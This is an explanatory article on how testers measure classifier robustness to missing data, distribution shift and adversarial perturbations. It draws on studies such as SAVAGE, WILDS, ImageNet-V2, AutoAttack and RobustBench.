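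Testers rarely know these probabilities, but they can train a second model on records without the deleted fields and measure its accuracy on new records. The true ceiling on accuracy without those fields should be at least that high, apart from sampling error.

### Systems that abstain or ask

A system can also decline to answer. Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025), in *Before the Clinic*, recommend that a medical system defer to a person when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. They suggest using coverage–error curves to check this behaviour before clinical use. These curves show how the share of cases the system answers (its coverage) and the error rate among those answers change as the threshold moves.

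In the questionnaire example, a system that always answers has 100% coverage and an 8% error rate, while one that abstains on the 200 uncertain cases has 80% coverage and no errors. If abstentions count as failures, the survival rates are 92% and 80%, so the system that makes no mistakes looks worse. If they are left out, a system can get a perfect score by answering only the easiest case. The fairest approach is to report the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

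The system that always answers makes 80 errors, and the one that abstains refers 200 cases to a person, so abstaining is better if a referral is less than 40% as bad as an error. Bakumenko and colleagues leave the threshold for developers and clinicians to choose together. Testers should also report how often a system abstains on complete records, because a survival rate excludes those cases.

Some systems can ask for the missing value. The tester still has the deleted answers, so they can supply one on request and score the final result. A system that always asks will do very well, so the score has to include the number of questions. With the questionnaires, 200 well-chosen questions are enough to get all 1,000 people right. This test may overstate how well the system would do if the gaps are MNAR, because someone who skipped a question on purpose may refuse to answer it later.

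### Searching for the most damaging gaps

Zhu and colleagues developed SAVAGE (Sensitivity Analysis Via Automatic Generation of Errors), an adversarial test that searches for the most harmful realistic data errors. These can be patterns of missing values, wrong labels or excluded records.

By default, SAVAGE damages the training data and scores the resulting model on clean test data. Its results therefore show how well a pipeline learns from faulty records, rather than survival rates. A tester could measure survival with a similar search that keeps the trained model fixed and deletes values from the test records.

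SAVAGE looks for a rule that picks out a group of records and deletes a value from them with some probability:

1. It starts with rules that use a single column, such as age.
2. For each rule, it tries different ranges and probabilities, using earlier results to choose the next ones to try.
3. For each setting, it damages the training data, runs the whole pipeline, including imputation and training, and scores the model.
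4. It keeps the most harmful rules and adds another column to each.
5. It stops when longer rules do no more harm or reach a set length.

Users can limit the share of damaged rows and exclude implausible rules. The search needs only the final score, so it works on any type of model.

Zhu and colleagues used seven data sets, ranging from 442 diabetes patients to 3.2 million loan applications. The others cover income, staff resignations, credit card defaults, police stops and a second group of diabetes patients. On the income data, they compared SAVAGE with random damage and with two data-poisoning attacks, BackGrad and GradCancel. The figures below are AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random high earner above a random low earner (0.5 is no better than guessing). The model is logistic regression, with an automated cleaning program handling the gaps:

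| Method | 10% of rows damaged | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of 100 random attempts | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| BackGrad | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| GradCancel | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| SAVAGE | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

Randomly damaging 50% of the rows affected the model no more than randomly damaging 10%. SAVAGE brought the model close to chance performance by damaging only 10% of the rows. At 50%, it was only slightly more effective than the poisoning attacks.

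SAVAGE's pattern also did more harm than patterns other researchers had designed by hand. On the second diabetes data set, the F1 score was 0.95 without gaps. With 10% of rows damaged, it fell to 0.88 under the hand-designed pattern and 0.81 under SAVAGE's. With 30% damaged, the scores were 0.87 and 0.36. At 10%, SAVAGE had selected patients with diabetes, no family history of it and at most two pregnancies.

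Unlike the hand-made patterns, this rule uses the diagnosis the model is supposed to predict. Zhu and colleagues consider such gaps realistic, citing loan records that lack repayment histories for the people most likely to default. That example supports the general type of rule, but a particular hospital's records may never have gaps that follow this one. The rules are readable, so someone who knows the hospital can judge. SAVAGE also picks its rules by their effect on the same test data it reports results for, so some of the harm could be specific to those records. On the loan data this seems a minor problem, because rules found with a 1% sample did similar harm on the full set.

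The imputation method also made a large difference in these experiments. With up to half the rows damaged, logistic regression on the income data had an AUC of 0.36 with median imputation and 0.67 with a method that fills gaps from similar records. For each method, the rows were damaged using the rule that SAVAGE had found most harmful to it.

Systematic gaps can also undermine abstention. Bakumenko and colleagues suggest deciding when to abstain using conformal prediction, which gives a range of answers that should contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. After Zhu and colleagues used SAVAGE to remove about a fifth of the values in one training column, the standard method's ranges contained the true answer 91.7% of the time, and those from a version designed for missing values did so 89% of the time. That version assumes that gaps don't depend on the answer once the other data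 are known, but SAVAGE's gaps did.

### Gaps in a signal and the loss of a whole source

Losing many values does little harm if the rest contain the same information. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) tested a system that uses long series of speed and friction measurements to detect faults in the spinning wheels that turn a satellite. Like a survival rate, their measure counts only the series that the system initially classified correctly.

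Longuet and colleagues made ten incomplete copies of each series by deleting measurements at random. The system summarises each copy as a histogram of sudden changes in friction, and a small neural network classifies the histogram. For each bar, the researchers found the lowest and highest values across the ten copies. They used a verification program to check whether the network gave the right answer for every histogram within those ranges. This is stricter than testing the ten copies alone, though another incomplete copy could still fall outside the ranges.

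Deleting 0.1% to 50% of the measurements made no radical difference for most fault types, whereas rescaling the signal by more than 2% strongly affected the results. Deletion probably had little effect because the histogram combines many measurements, so its shape stays much the same when scattered ones are lost. Random deletion doesn't test the loss of one continuous stretch, which is more likely in a radio failure and might remove the only sudden change in the series.

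Hospitals can lose a whole source of data in the same way. Bakumenko and colleagues describe a system that combines clinical notes with physiological measurements, and they recommend that it fall back on the measurements when there are no notes. Deleting fields independently almost never simulates such a loss. If five fields come from the laboratory and each goes missing with probability 0.1, all five disappear together in only one record in 100,000, so the tester has to remove them together.

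Testers need to compare the result with that of a model trained only on the remaining source. Suppose a system that combines notes and measurements classifies 900 patients correctly with both sources, but only 700 of them without the notes, a survival rate of 78%. If a model trained only on measurements classifies 780 of the same 900 correctly, the developers could reduce the loss from 200 correct classifications to 120 by switching to that model whenever the notes are missing.

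## How is survival under distribution shift measured?

Testers measure survival under distribution shift by comparing a system's accuracy on two populations of inputs. A difference in accuracy can have several causes.

### Four kinds of shift

Let X be an input, such as a chest X-ray, and Y its correct label, here "pneumonia" or "healthy". P(X) describes which inputs occur and how often, P(Y) how common each label is, and P(Y | X) how likely each label is for a given input. The usual names for shifts depend on what changes:

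- Covariate shift: P(X) changes but P(Y | X) doesn't. A new hospital's scanner produces greyer images, but any given image would still get the same diagnosis.
- Label shift: P(Y) changes, but the inputs that go with each label, P(X | Y), don't. More patients have pneumonia in winter, but pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in summer.
- Concept shift: P(Y | X) changes. American cardiologists lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140 to 130 in 2017, so the correct label for a reading of 135 changed from "not high" to "high".
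- Subpopulation shift: the population contains the same groups in different proportions. A model that learned mostly from adults moves to a clinic that treats mostly children.

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of real-world shifts, express a population as a mixture:

P = Σ q_d × P_d

Here P_d is the distribution within group d, and q_d is that group's share of the population. In a subpopulation shift, only the shares change. If the new population consists of groups that were absent from training, such as a new hospital, the problem is called domain generalization.

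The kinds of shift overlap. Suppose a certain shadow appears on 80% of X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of healthy ones. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has a 47% chance of having the disease. If half of patients have pneumonia, the chance is 89%. So a pure label shift also changes P(Y | X), even though the disease and the scanner stay the same. Real shifts usually combine several kinds. Gupta and Passerone point out that medical image collections differ in their patients, imaging protocols and equipment.

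Concept shift needs separate treatment because the correct answer for the same input has changed. A model that still labels 135 "not high" is out of date, and making it more robust to changes in the input wouldn't help.

### No clean version to compare

A survival rate needs a clean version of each input. An X-ray from a new hospital has none, because nobody took the same picture of the same patient at the old hospital. Survival per input is therefore undefined, and the nearest substitute is a ratio:

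accuracy ratio = accuracy on the new population ÷ accuracy on the original population

The ratio compares a system's accuracy at the new site with its accuracy at the old one. It can't show what share of right answers survived, because the two accuracies are measured on entirely different inputs.

Label shift can lower the ratio even if the system treats every input exactly as before. Suppose a classifier is right about 95% of healthy patients and 70% of pneumonia patients. At the first hospital, 90% of patients are healthy, and at the second, half are:

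- first hospital: 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%
- second hospital: 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%

The ratio is 89.2%, which looks like a loss of about 11%. A classifier that moved in the opposite direction would have an apparent survival rate of 112%.

A tester can correct for this by applying the old accuracy for each label to the new mix of labels. If the classifier's real accuracy at the second hospital were 78%, the change in mix would account for 10 points of the 14.5-point drop. The other 4.5 points would have to come from something else, such as the scanner.

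One such explanation is that the new inputs are harder for any model. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that finds wheat heads in photographs, trained on European fields and tested on North American ones. If the wheat grows more densely in the North American fields, the heads are harder to tell apart, and even a model trained on those fields would miss some.

The best way to separate difficulty from unfamiliarity is to keep the test population fixed and change the training data. The tester trains a second model partly on images from the new regions, then tests both models on new-region images. In WILDS, the model trained partly on new-region images scored 63.3% and the other scored 49.6%, so unfamiliarity explains most or all of that gap.

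This method needs plenty of labelled data from the new population, which testers often lack. Instead, they usually test one model on held-out data from its original population and then on data from the new one. Koh and colleagues consider this reasonable when there are many interchangeable sites, such as hundreds of wildlife cameras divided at random between training and testing. With only a few hospitals, the model could score lower just because the new hospital has harder cases.

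### New photographs from the same source

Even a small, unintended shift can matter. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-V2, a second test set of 10,000 images, by repeating the procedure used for the first. They took photographs uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals and paid online workers to check them under the original instructions.

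| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Accuracy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 77.9% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 83.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 85.6% |
| PNASNet-Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 87.1% |

With 10,000 images, sampling error is only about one percentage point, so chance can't explain these drops. The evidence is also against overfitting to the original test set, which researchers had used for years to tune their models. The newest models had benefited from the most tuning, so overfitting should have made them drop the most, but they dropped slightly less than older models. The ranking of the models also hardly changed.

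Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. They reproduced the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate photographs. People do about equally well on both sets, according to later work cited by Taori and colleagues, so the extra difficulty seems to affect models much more than people.

### Shifts from real applications

WILDS covers larger shifts that developers would expect to meet in practice. It has ten datasets, and these are the 2020 results for standard models on six of them:

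| Dataset and task | What is new in the test | Measure | Comparison score | Score under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17: tumours in tissue | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| iWildCam: animal species | Cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| GlobalWheat: heads of wheat | Places and times | Accuracy | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| FMoW: land use from satellites | Years | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
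| Py150: code completion | Code repositories | Accuracy | 75.4% | 67.9% |
| CivilComments: toxic comments | Focus on one group | Accuracy in the worst group | 92.2% (average) | 56.0% |

(Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the separate categories, so a rare animal counts as much as a common one.)

Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops, so these drops do not estimate the effect of a typical shift. They also tried datasets on which performance barely fell, including ones for recognizing objects for self-driving cars in different locations and classifying Yelp reviews by different users.

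A single trained model can also be unrepresentative. When Koh and colleagues repeated the training for Camelyon17, accuracy at the new hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points across runs. A developer who trained only one model could easily have reported 64% or 77%.

### Accuracy on the line

A model's accuracy on familiar data often predicts its accuracy on new data well. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on its original population against its accuracy on a shifted one. For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line, though not on the diagonal where the two accuracies would be equal. R², the share of the variation the line explains, was 0.996 for 219 models tested on ImageNet-V2 and 0.984 for 162 models tested on satellite images.

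The line fits best after a probit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100% so that the step from 98% to 99% is larger than the step from 50% to 51%. Among models trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as deep networks. Longer training or more data of the same kind moved a model along the line but not above it.

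Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of how such a line could arise. Picture two categories as two round clouds of points. The shift multiplies the distance between their centres by α and their spread by γ, and also moves them in a random direction. In high dimensions, a classifier that draws a straight boundary will then have:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy)

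Φ⁻¹ is the probit transformation. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a classifier with 95% accuracy falls to about 87.5%, and one with 99% falls to about 95%. The result requires the random direction to be independent of the classifier. If someone who knows the classifiers picks the direction, the linear relationship may no longer hold.

Taori and colleagues found a sharp bend in the relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, and above that point ImageNet-A accuracy rose steeply.

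### Effective robustness

As with corruption scores, a higher score after a shift may only reflect better accuracy in general. Taori and colleagues therefore measure how far a model is above the line:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new population − accuracy predicted from the original population

They compare a hypothetical model that falls from 80% to 75% with one that falls from 90% to 76%. Suppose the new population is ImageNet-V2, where Recht and colleagues' line is:

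predicted new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

The predictions are 68.6% for the model that scored 75% and 79.7% for the model that scored 76%, so their effective robustness is +6.4 and −3.7 points, respectively. (Taori and colleagues fit their line on a transformed scale, which would give slightly different figures.) Someone choosing a model for the new photographs should still prefer the one that scores 76%.

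For this reason, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the new population when developers add a particular technique to a model. A technique can raise effective robustness while lowering relative robustness. In one test, they scored models on the worst frame from a short stretch of video. Models trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but for ResNet-50 models the average relative robustness was −8.5. The training reduced the drop in accuracy from one frame to another but lowered accuracy overall.

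Among the more accurate models, those furthest above the line on newly collected photographs were mostly trained on much larger image collections. The gains were small, with a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 categories 2.1 points above the line and several models trained on a billion Instagram pictures 1.5 points above it. More data didn't always help, as a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million pictures was 0.2 points below the line.

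When models are trained on different data, it is also unclear which population counts as the original one. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, used ImageNet-V2 to test models trained on ImageNet and models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned web photographs. The YFCC models generally looked more robust when ImageNet was treated as the original set, and the ImageNet models did when YFCC was. Each group scored lower on the original set it hadn't been trained on, so the line predicted a lower ImageNet-V2 score for that group, and its actual score looked better by comparison.

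The proposed solution is to predict the new accuracy from both starting sets. In a similar comparison on small photographs, the apparent advantage of models trained on ImageNet fell from 3.9 points to 0.6. Earlier claims that CLIP and similar models were unusually robust were based on ImageNet alone as the starting set, and those gains also shrank.

The method also works for tabular data. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) plots models' scores on the population they were trained on against their scores on another. It uses macro F1 as well as accuracy because shifts often come with class imbalance. For example, a program that calls every patient healthy would have 90% and 50% accuracy in the two hospitals above, but its macro F1 would be only 0.47 and 0.33, showing that it is useless at both.

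### Where the line breaks down

Miller and colleagues found exceptions themselves. On Camelyon17, models with 95% accuracy at the hospitals they were trained on had anywhere from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital, so the new hospital could have learned almost nothing about its own risk from the accuracy at the training hospitals.

One likely cause of such failures is a spurious correlation, a pattern that helps a model on the original population but not on the new one. Suppose staff at one hospital use a portable X-ray machine for the sickest patients, who are too ill to leave their beds. A model can then improve its score by recognising images from portable machines, but this produces false alarms at a hospital that uses them for everyone.

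*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reproduces this with handwritten digits whose colour usually matches the digit. When some training labels were wrong and the models fitted them all, higher accuracy on the original population went with lower accuracy on the new one. When the labels were clean or training stopped early, the two accuracies rose together, as they usually do.

The relationship can also curve. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes a moon-shaped pattern when there is a spurious correlation. A popular shortcut estimates accuracy on unlabelled data from how often pairs of models agree. It would probably overestimate a model's accuracy in this case, because agreement lay above accuracy when the spurious correlation was present, whereas the two followed almost the same pattern without it.

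Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, present the strongest recent evidence against using accuracy on familiar data to predict accuracy on new data. They trained 1,800 models to detect abnormal chest X-rays using four collections, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. The two accuracies had a correlation of 0.86 across all the test images, but −0.60 in a subset of 55,000 (77%) found by a search program.

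Both figures can be true because the remaining images can outweigh the subset. Here is an invented example with 1,000 X-rays and two models:

| Model | Accuracy on familiar X-rays | Right in the subset of 770 | Right among the other 230 | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| B | 90% | 580 | 190 | 770 |

Model B is better overall and worse for more than three-quarters of the patients.

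A search through so many images could find an unusual subset by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images using one set of models and measured the correlation with another. Random subsets kept the upward trend, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. The reversal was weaker when the two sets of models had different designs, and its extent varied widely between datasets. In PACS, which tests whether models trained on photographs and paintings can recognise sketches, the largest subset with a clear reversal had only 250 of 3,929 images. Because the search selected subsets for their reversed trend, it doesn't show that any clinic would encounter such a group naturally.

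*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that a benchmark is unsuitable for testing reliance on spurious patterns if in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy have a strong positive correlation on it, because the shift leaves those patterns largely intact. Most leading benchmarks fail by that standard. The paper recommends looking for events that break such patterns, such as a pandemic.

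Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, without training them further. The correlation on the chest X-ray subset was 0.94. They don't take this as proof of robustness, because both populations may have been new to the models or both may have been in their training data.

### Worst-group accuracy

A tester who knows which groups matter can measure accuracy on each group and report the lowest result, called worst-group accuracy. In CivilComments, where the groups depend on which demographic identities a comment mentions, one model had an average accuracy of 92.2% but a worst-group accuracy of only 56.0%.

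The measure is useful when nobody knows the future mix of groups. Overall accuracy is an average of the group accuracies, weighted by each group's share:

overall accuracy = Σ q_d × accuracy in group d ≥ worst-group accuracy

In the pneumonia example, accuracy can't fall below 70%, whatever the mix of healthy and sick patients. The guarantee fails if accuracy within a group changes, as it might with a new scanner, or if a new group appears.

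Small groups can make the worst score misleading. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% on each of 16 groups, and the tester has 100 inputs per group. The lowest measured score will usually be about 85% by chance alone. The problem gets worse with thousands of groups, such as the individual reviewers in WILDS's Amazon dataset. There, Koh and colleagues report the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, so one reviewer's unusually low score can't determine the result.

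### When gains don't carry over

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) trains directly for the worst group by giving extra weight to whichever group the model currently performs worst on. It raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 56.0% to 70.0%. It didn't beat standard training on the other nine WILDS datasets, and it lowered the score on the animal species dataset from 31.0 to 23.9.

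The method suits CivilComments because the worst-performing group was a minority in the training data, so training could give its examples more weight. A new hospital or wildlife camera has no examples in the training data. Giving more weight to the old hospitals with the worst results helps only if the new one has similar problems.

The effect of additional training data depends on the shift too. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet moved models to a different line for wildlife cameras but left them on the same line for satellite images. They suggest that ImageNet's varied camera angles may prepare a model for new wildlife cameras but not for satellite images, which are always taken from above. Zimmerli and colleagues compared four CLIP models that shared a design but were trained on different image collections, and found that each had its own pattern of weaknesses across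 the types of alteration.

Koh and colleagues cite a method that improved robustness on a standard photograph dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images. For their own benchmark, they choose each model's settings using a third population, such as a separate set of wildlife cameras, and keep the final test cameras out of training and tuning.

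## How is survival against adversarial inputs measured?

Testers measure survival against adversarial inputs by setting limits on what an attacker may do, then searching within those limits for a change that makes the system fail. An input counts as surviving if the search finds no such change, so the measured rate is an upper limit on true survival.

### The attacker and the budget

A threat model defines what an attacker knows, may change and is trying to achieve. A common one for image classifiers gives the attacker full knowledge of the model, lets them change every colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, and counts any wrong answer as a successful attack.

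*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) distinguishes three levels of attacker access. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the probabilities the model returns. A gradient attacker can also find out how a small change in each pixel would affect the model's error. An attacker with full access knows the model's design and all its parameters.

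Costa, Roxo and colleagues (2023) write in *How Deep Learning Sees the World* that real attackers almost never have a model's design or training data. Carlini and Wagner (2016) assume full access anyway in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, because someone who can query a model can train a substitute, attack that, and use the resulting images against the original.

The survival rate also depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong answer, such as "motorcycle" for a photograph of a pedestrian. Targeted attacks are harder, so more inputs usually survive them.

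The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. Testers usually rescale colour values to run from 0 to 1 and measure the change in one of two ways:

- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, like the straight-line distance between two points.

Suppose an attacker changes 100 pixel values in a picture by 0.05 each. The L∞ norm of the change is 0.05 and the L2 norm is √(100 × 0.05²) = 0.5. Changing a single value by 0.5 gives the same L2 norm but an L∞ norm ten times as large. An L∞ limit therefore allows faint changes all over a picture, while an L2 limit also allows a strong change in a few places.

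Costa and colleagues give the usual L∞ budgets as 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Much smaller changes can make an undefended model fail. Carlini and Wagner caused an ImageNet classifier to fail by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change nobody can see.

Once the budget is fixed, adversarial survival is the share of initially correct inputs for which every permitted change leaves the answer correct:

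S(ε) = P(f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | f(x) = y)

Here f is the classifier, x the input, y its correct label, δ the change to x and ‖δ‖ the size of that change. Testers can't try every permitted change. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, and a budget of 8 steps up or down allows up to 17 settings for each, so the number of permitted images can have more than 3,700 digits.

### How projected gradient descent searches

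The most common search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 90% and 2.3 when p is 10%, so the attacker tries to increase it:

1. Start from the original photograph or a random point within the budget.
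2. Calculate the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss.
3. Move every value a small step in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Move any value that is now outside the budget back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, and record a failure if the model's answer becomes wrong.

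For an L∞ budget, one round is:

new image = projection of (current image + α × sign of the gradient)

α is the step size. Suppose a colour value starts at 100, the budget is 8 and the step size is 3. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 103, then 106, then 109, which the projection reduces to 108.

The gradient is reliable only close to the current image, so the attacker has to recalculate it after each step. This is why the many-step attack on ConvNeXt-L in the earlier example did much more damage than the single-step attack. PGD can still get stuck at an image where every small step lowers the loss, even though a more damaging image exists elsewhere within the budget. Testers often restart it from several random points to reduce this risk.

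Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, identify two other common reasons PGD fails. It uses a fixed step size, although the best size varies between models and during the search, and it uses cross-entropy loss, which stops working when a model is extremely confident.

Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a score of 2 and "bear" a score of 0, which makes the probability of "dog" 88%. If a developer multiplies all the classifier's scores by 100, its decisions stay the same. But the probability of "dog" is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, and the gradient becomes zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, so the test counts the image as having survived.

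Rounding can also matter in less extreme cases. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), a study of models that combine images and text, reports that attacks calculated with 32-bit numbers were significantly stronger than those calculated with 16-bit numbers. A tester who uses 16-bit numbers to save time can therefore get a higher survival rate for the same model.

### Combining attacks

Croce and Hein combined four attacks in a package called AutoAttack, which has become the standard test for image classifiers. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They begin with large steps, halve them when progress stalls and continue from the best image found so far. One uses cross-entropy and the other uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores:

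loss = −(score of the correct answer − highest other score) ÷ (highest score − third-highest score)

With scores of 5 for "dog", 3 for "bear" and 1 for "cat", the loss for a photograph of a dog is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the loss.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients. It tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help the attack, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

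An input survives AutoAttack only if it survives all four of its attacks. Suppose three attacks leave 60%, 58% and 55% of the initially correct inputs correctly classified. If the weaker attacks break only inputs that the strongest one also breaks, joint survival is 55%. If the attacks succeed independently, it is 0.60 × 0.58 × 0.55, or about 19%. It could also be zero, because the three failure rates add up to 127%. Quoting the lowest rate or the average would overstate survival in most cases.

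In practice, attacks often break many of the same inputs. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, the documentation of a public leaderboard for defended image classifiers, demonstrate this with 50 CIFAR-10 photographs:

| Attack | Photographs still right | Robust accuracy | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 92% | 100% |
| Ordinary PGD | 29 | 58% | 63.0% |
| Self-adjusting PGD with cross-entropy | 27 | 54% | 58.7% |
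| The same, then self-adjusting PGD with the other loss | 26 | 52% | 56.5% |

With the same classifier and budget, the survival rate fell by 6.5 percentage points as the search improved. The additional attack broke only one more photograph on this model, but it is more useful on models where the first attack fails for a technical reason, such as a zero gradient.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 publications. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but two cases, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences but don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

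### Defences that obstructed the search

A defence can raise the measured survival rate by making damaging changes rarer or by making them harder to find. In gradient masking, the defence only makes them harder to find, by hiding useful gradient information.

An early example is defensive distillation, which trains a second network to copy the probabilities produced by a first one. The scores are divided by a constant during training but not during use, so in use they become very large and the gradient can vanish, as in the "dog" example. The method seemed to reduce the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built attacks that used the scores instead of the probabilities and found adversarial versions of 100% of the images, which showed that the earlier attacks had missed damaging changes that already existed.

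In 2018, Athalye and colleagues broke seven defences from a single conference, as Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, a review of adversarial testing, recounts. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) lists the three causes of misleading gradients that they identified:

- Shattered gradients occur when part of the system changes its output in jumps, as JPEG compression does, so the gradient is missing or wrong.
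- Stochastic gradients occur when the system includes a random step, so the gradient from one run may not suit the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients become too small or too large to use.

Researchers responded with adaptive attacks, which they design for a particular defence after studying how it works. If a compression step blocks the gradient, for example, the attacker can run the real step when checking the model's answer but replace it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. If the defence uses randomness, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs.

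Researchers kept publishing defences that gave almost no protection. A late-2020 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard lists four published defences with clean accuracy of 89% to 94% and robust accuracy of 0.00% to 1.35%. Talluri describes a similar result from 2025 for diffusion purification, which cleans up a picture with an image generator before classifying it. Earlier tests had calculated the gradients incorrectly and used too few random runs, and the apparent robustness collapsed when researchers corrected both mistakes.

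AutoAttack can also fail. Boytsov and colleagues placed a small image-cleaning network in front of a trained classifier and trained only that network, for at most one pass through the data. PGD with 50 steps and five restarts then reduced accuracy by only a few percentage points, although an adaptive attack succeeded almost every time. Square Attack was partly effective because it doesn't need gradients. Boytsov and colleagues blocked it by building three such models and choosing one at random for each query, which makes it hard to tell whether a change in the output came from the change to the image.

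On CIFAR-10, a version of this system built on adversarially trained classifiers had 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but 18.2% under an adaptive attack. AutoAttack detects randomness, but it only prints an easily missed warning and suggests a version of itself that uses only gradient attacks, which the masking defeats.

Testers can look for signs of masking, such as a single-step attack doing better than a many-step one, or an attacker with less knowledge doing better than one with more. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) uses a more direct check. In an undefended model, the loss rises quickly in the direction of the gradient, so if it doesn't in the model being tested, the gradient may be useless to an attacker. Testers can also try a very large budget. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every photograph into the same plain grey, so accuracy above chance would mean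 the search had failed.

Passing these checks doesn't rule out masking. *Guidance Through Surrogate* found defences that generally passed the standard checks but still seemed to mask gradients. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) identifies a subtler cause of overestimated robustness: one part of the loss dominates the gradient and steers the attack's search in a poor direction. Talluri reports that an attack designed for this problem beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

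The most reliable defence so far is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model throughout training and teach it the correct answers for the attacked images. Most models at the top of the leaderboard use it. However, it doesn't guarantee robustness, and neither does surviving an adaptive attack, because someone may design a better attack later.

### Proofs give a lower limit

Mathematical proofs of robustness, also called certification, work from the other side. The share of initially correct inputs with such a proof is a lower limit on survival, because some inputs without a proof may be safe too. Together, attacks and proofs divide the inputs into three groups. With invented figures for the 900 photographs that a classifier got right, the groups might be:

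| Result | Photographs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A proof shows that no permitted change works | 450 | 50% |
| Neither a proof nor a successful attack | 180 | 20% |
| An attack works | 270 | 30% |

True survival on these photographs is between 50% and 70%. A better attack could lower the upper limit by making the model misclassify some of the 180 undecided photographs, and a better proof method could raise the lower limit by proving that others survive. Both limits must refer to the same model, budget and photographs.

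The gap can be wide because most proofs rely on approximations. In 2020, Croce and Hein found that provable defences were not yet competitive with adversarial training on data such as CIFAR-10 with large perturbations. These defences included randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. The lower limit also depends on correct software. Talluri cites SoundnessBench, a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established verification programs.

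### The best published results

RobustBench ranks models by robust accuracy at a fixed budget. The table published with version 1.1.1 of its software has these models in first place:

| Dataset and budget | Leading model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 78.7% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 88.9% |
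| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 56.7% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% | 75.9% |

(The survival rate is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, which is exact for a worst-case test of this kind.)

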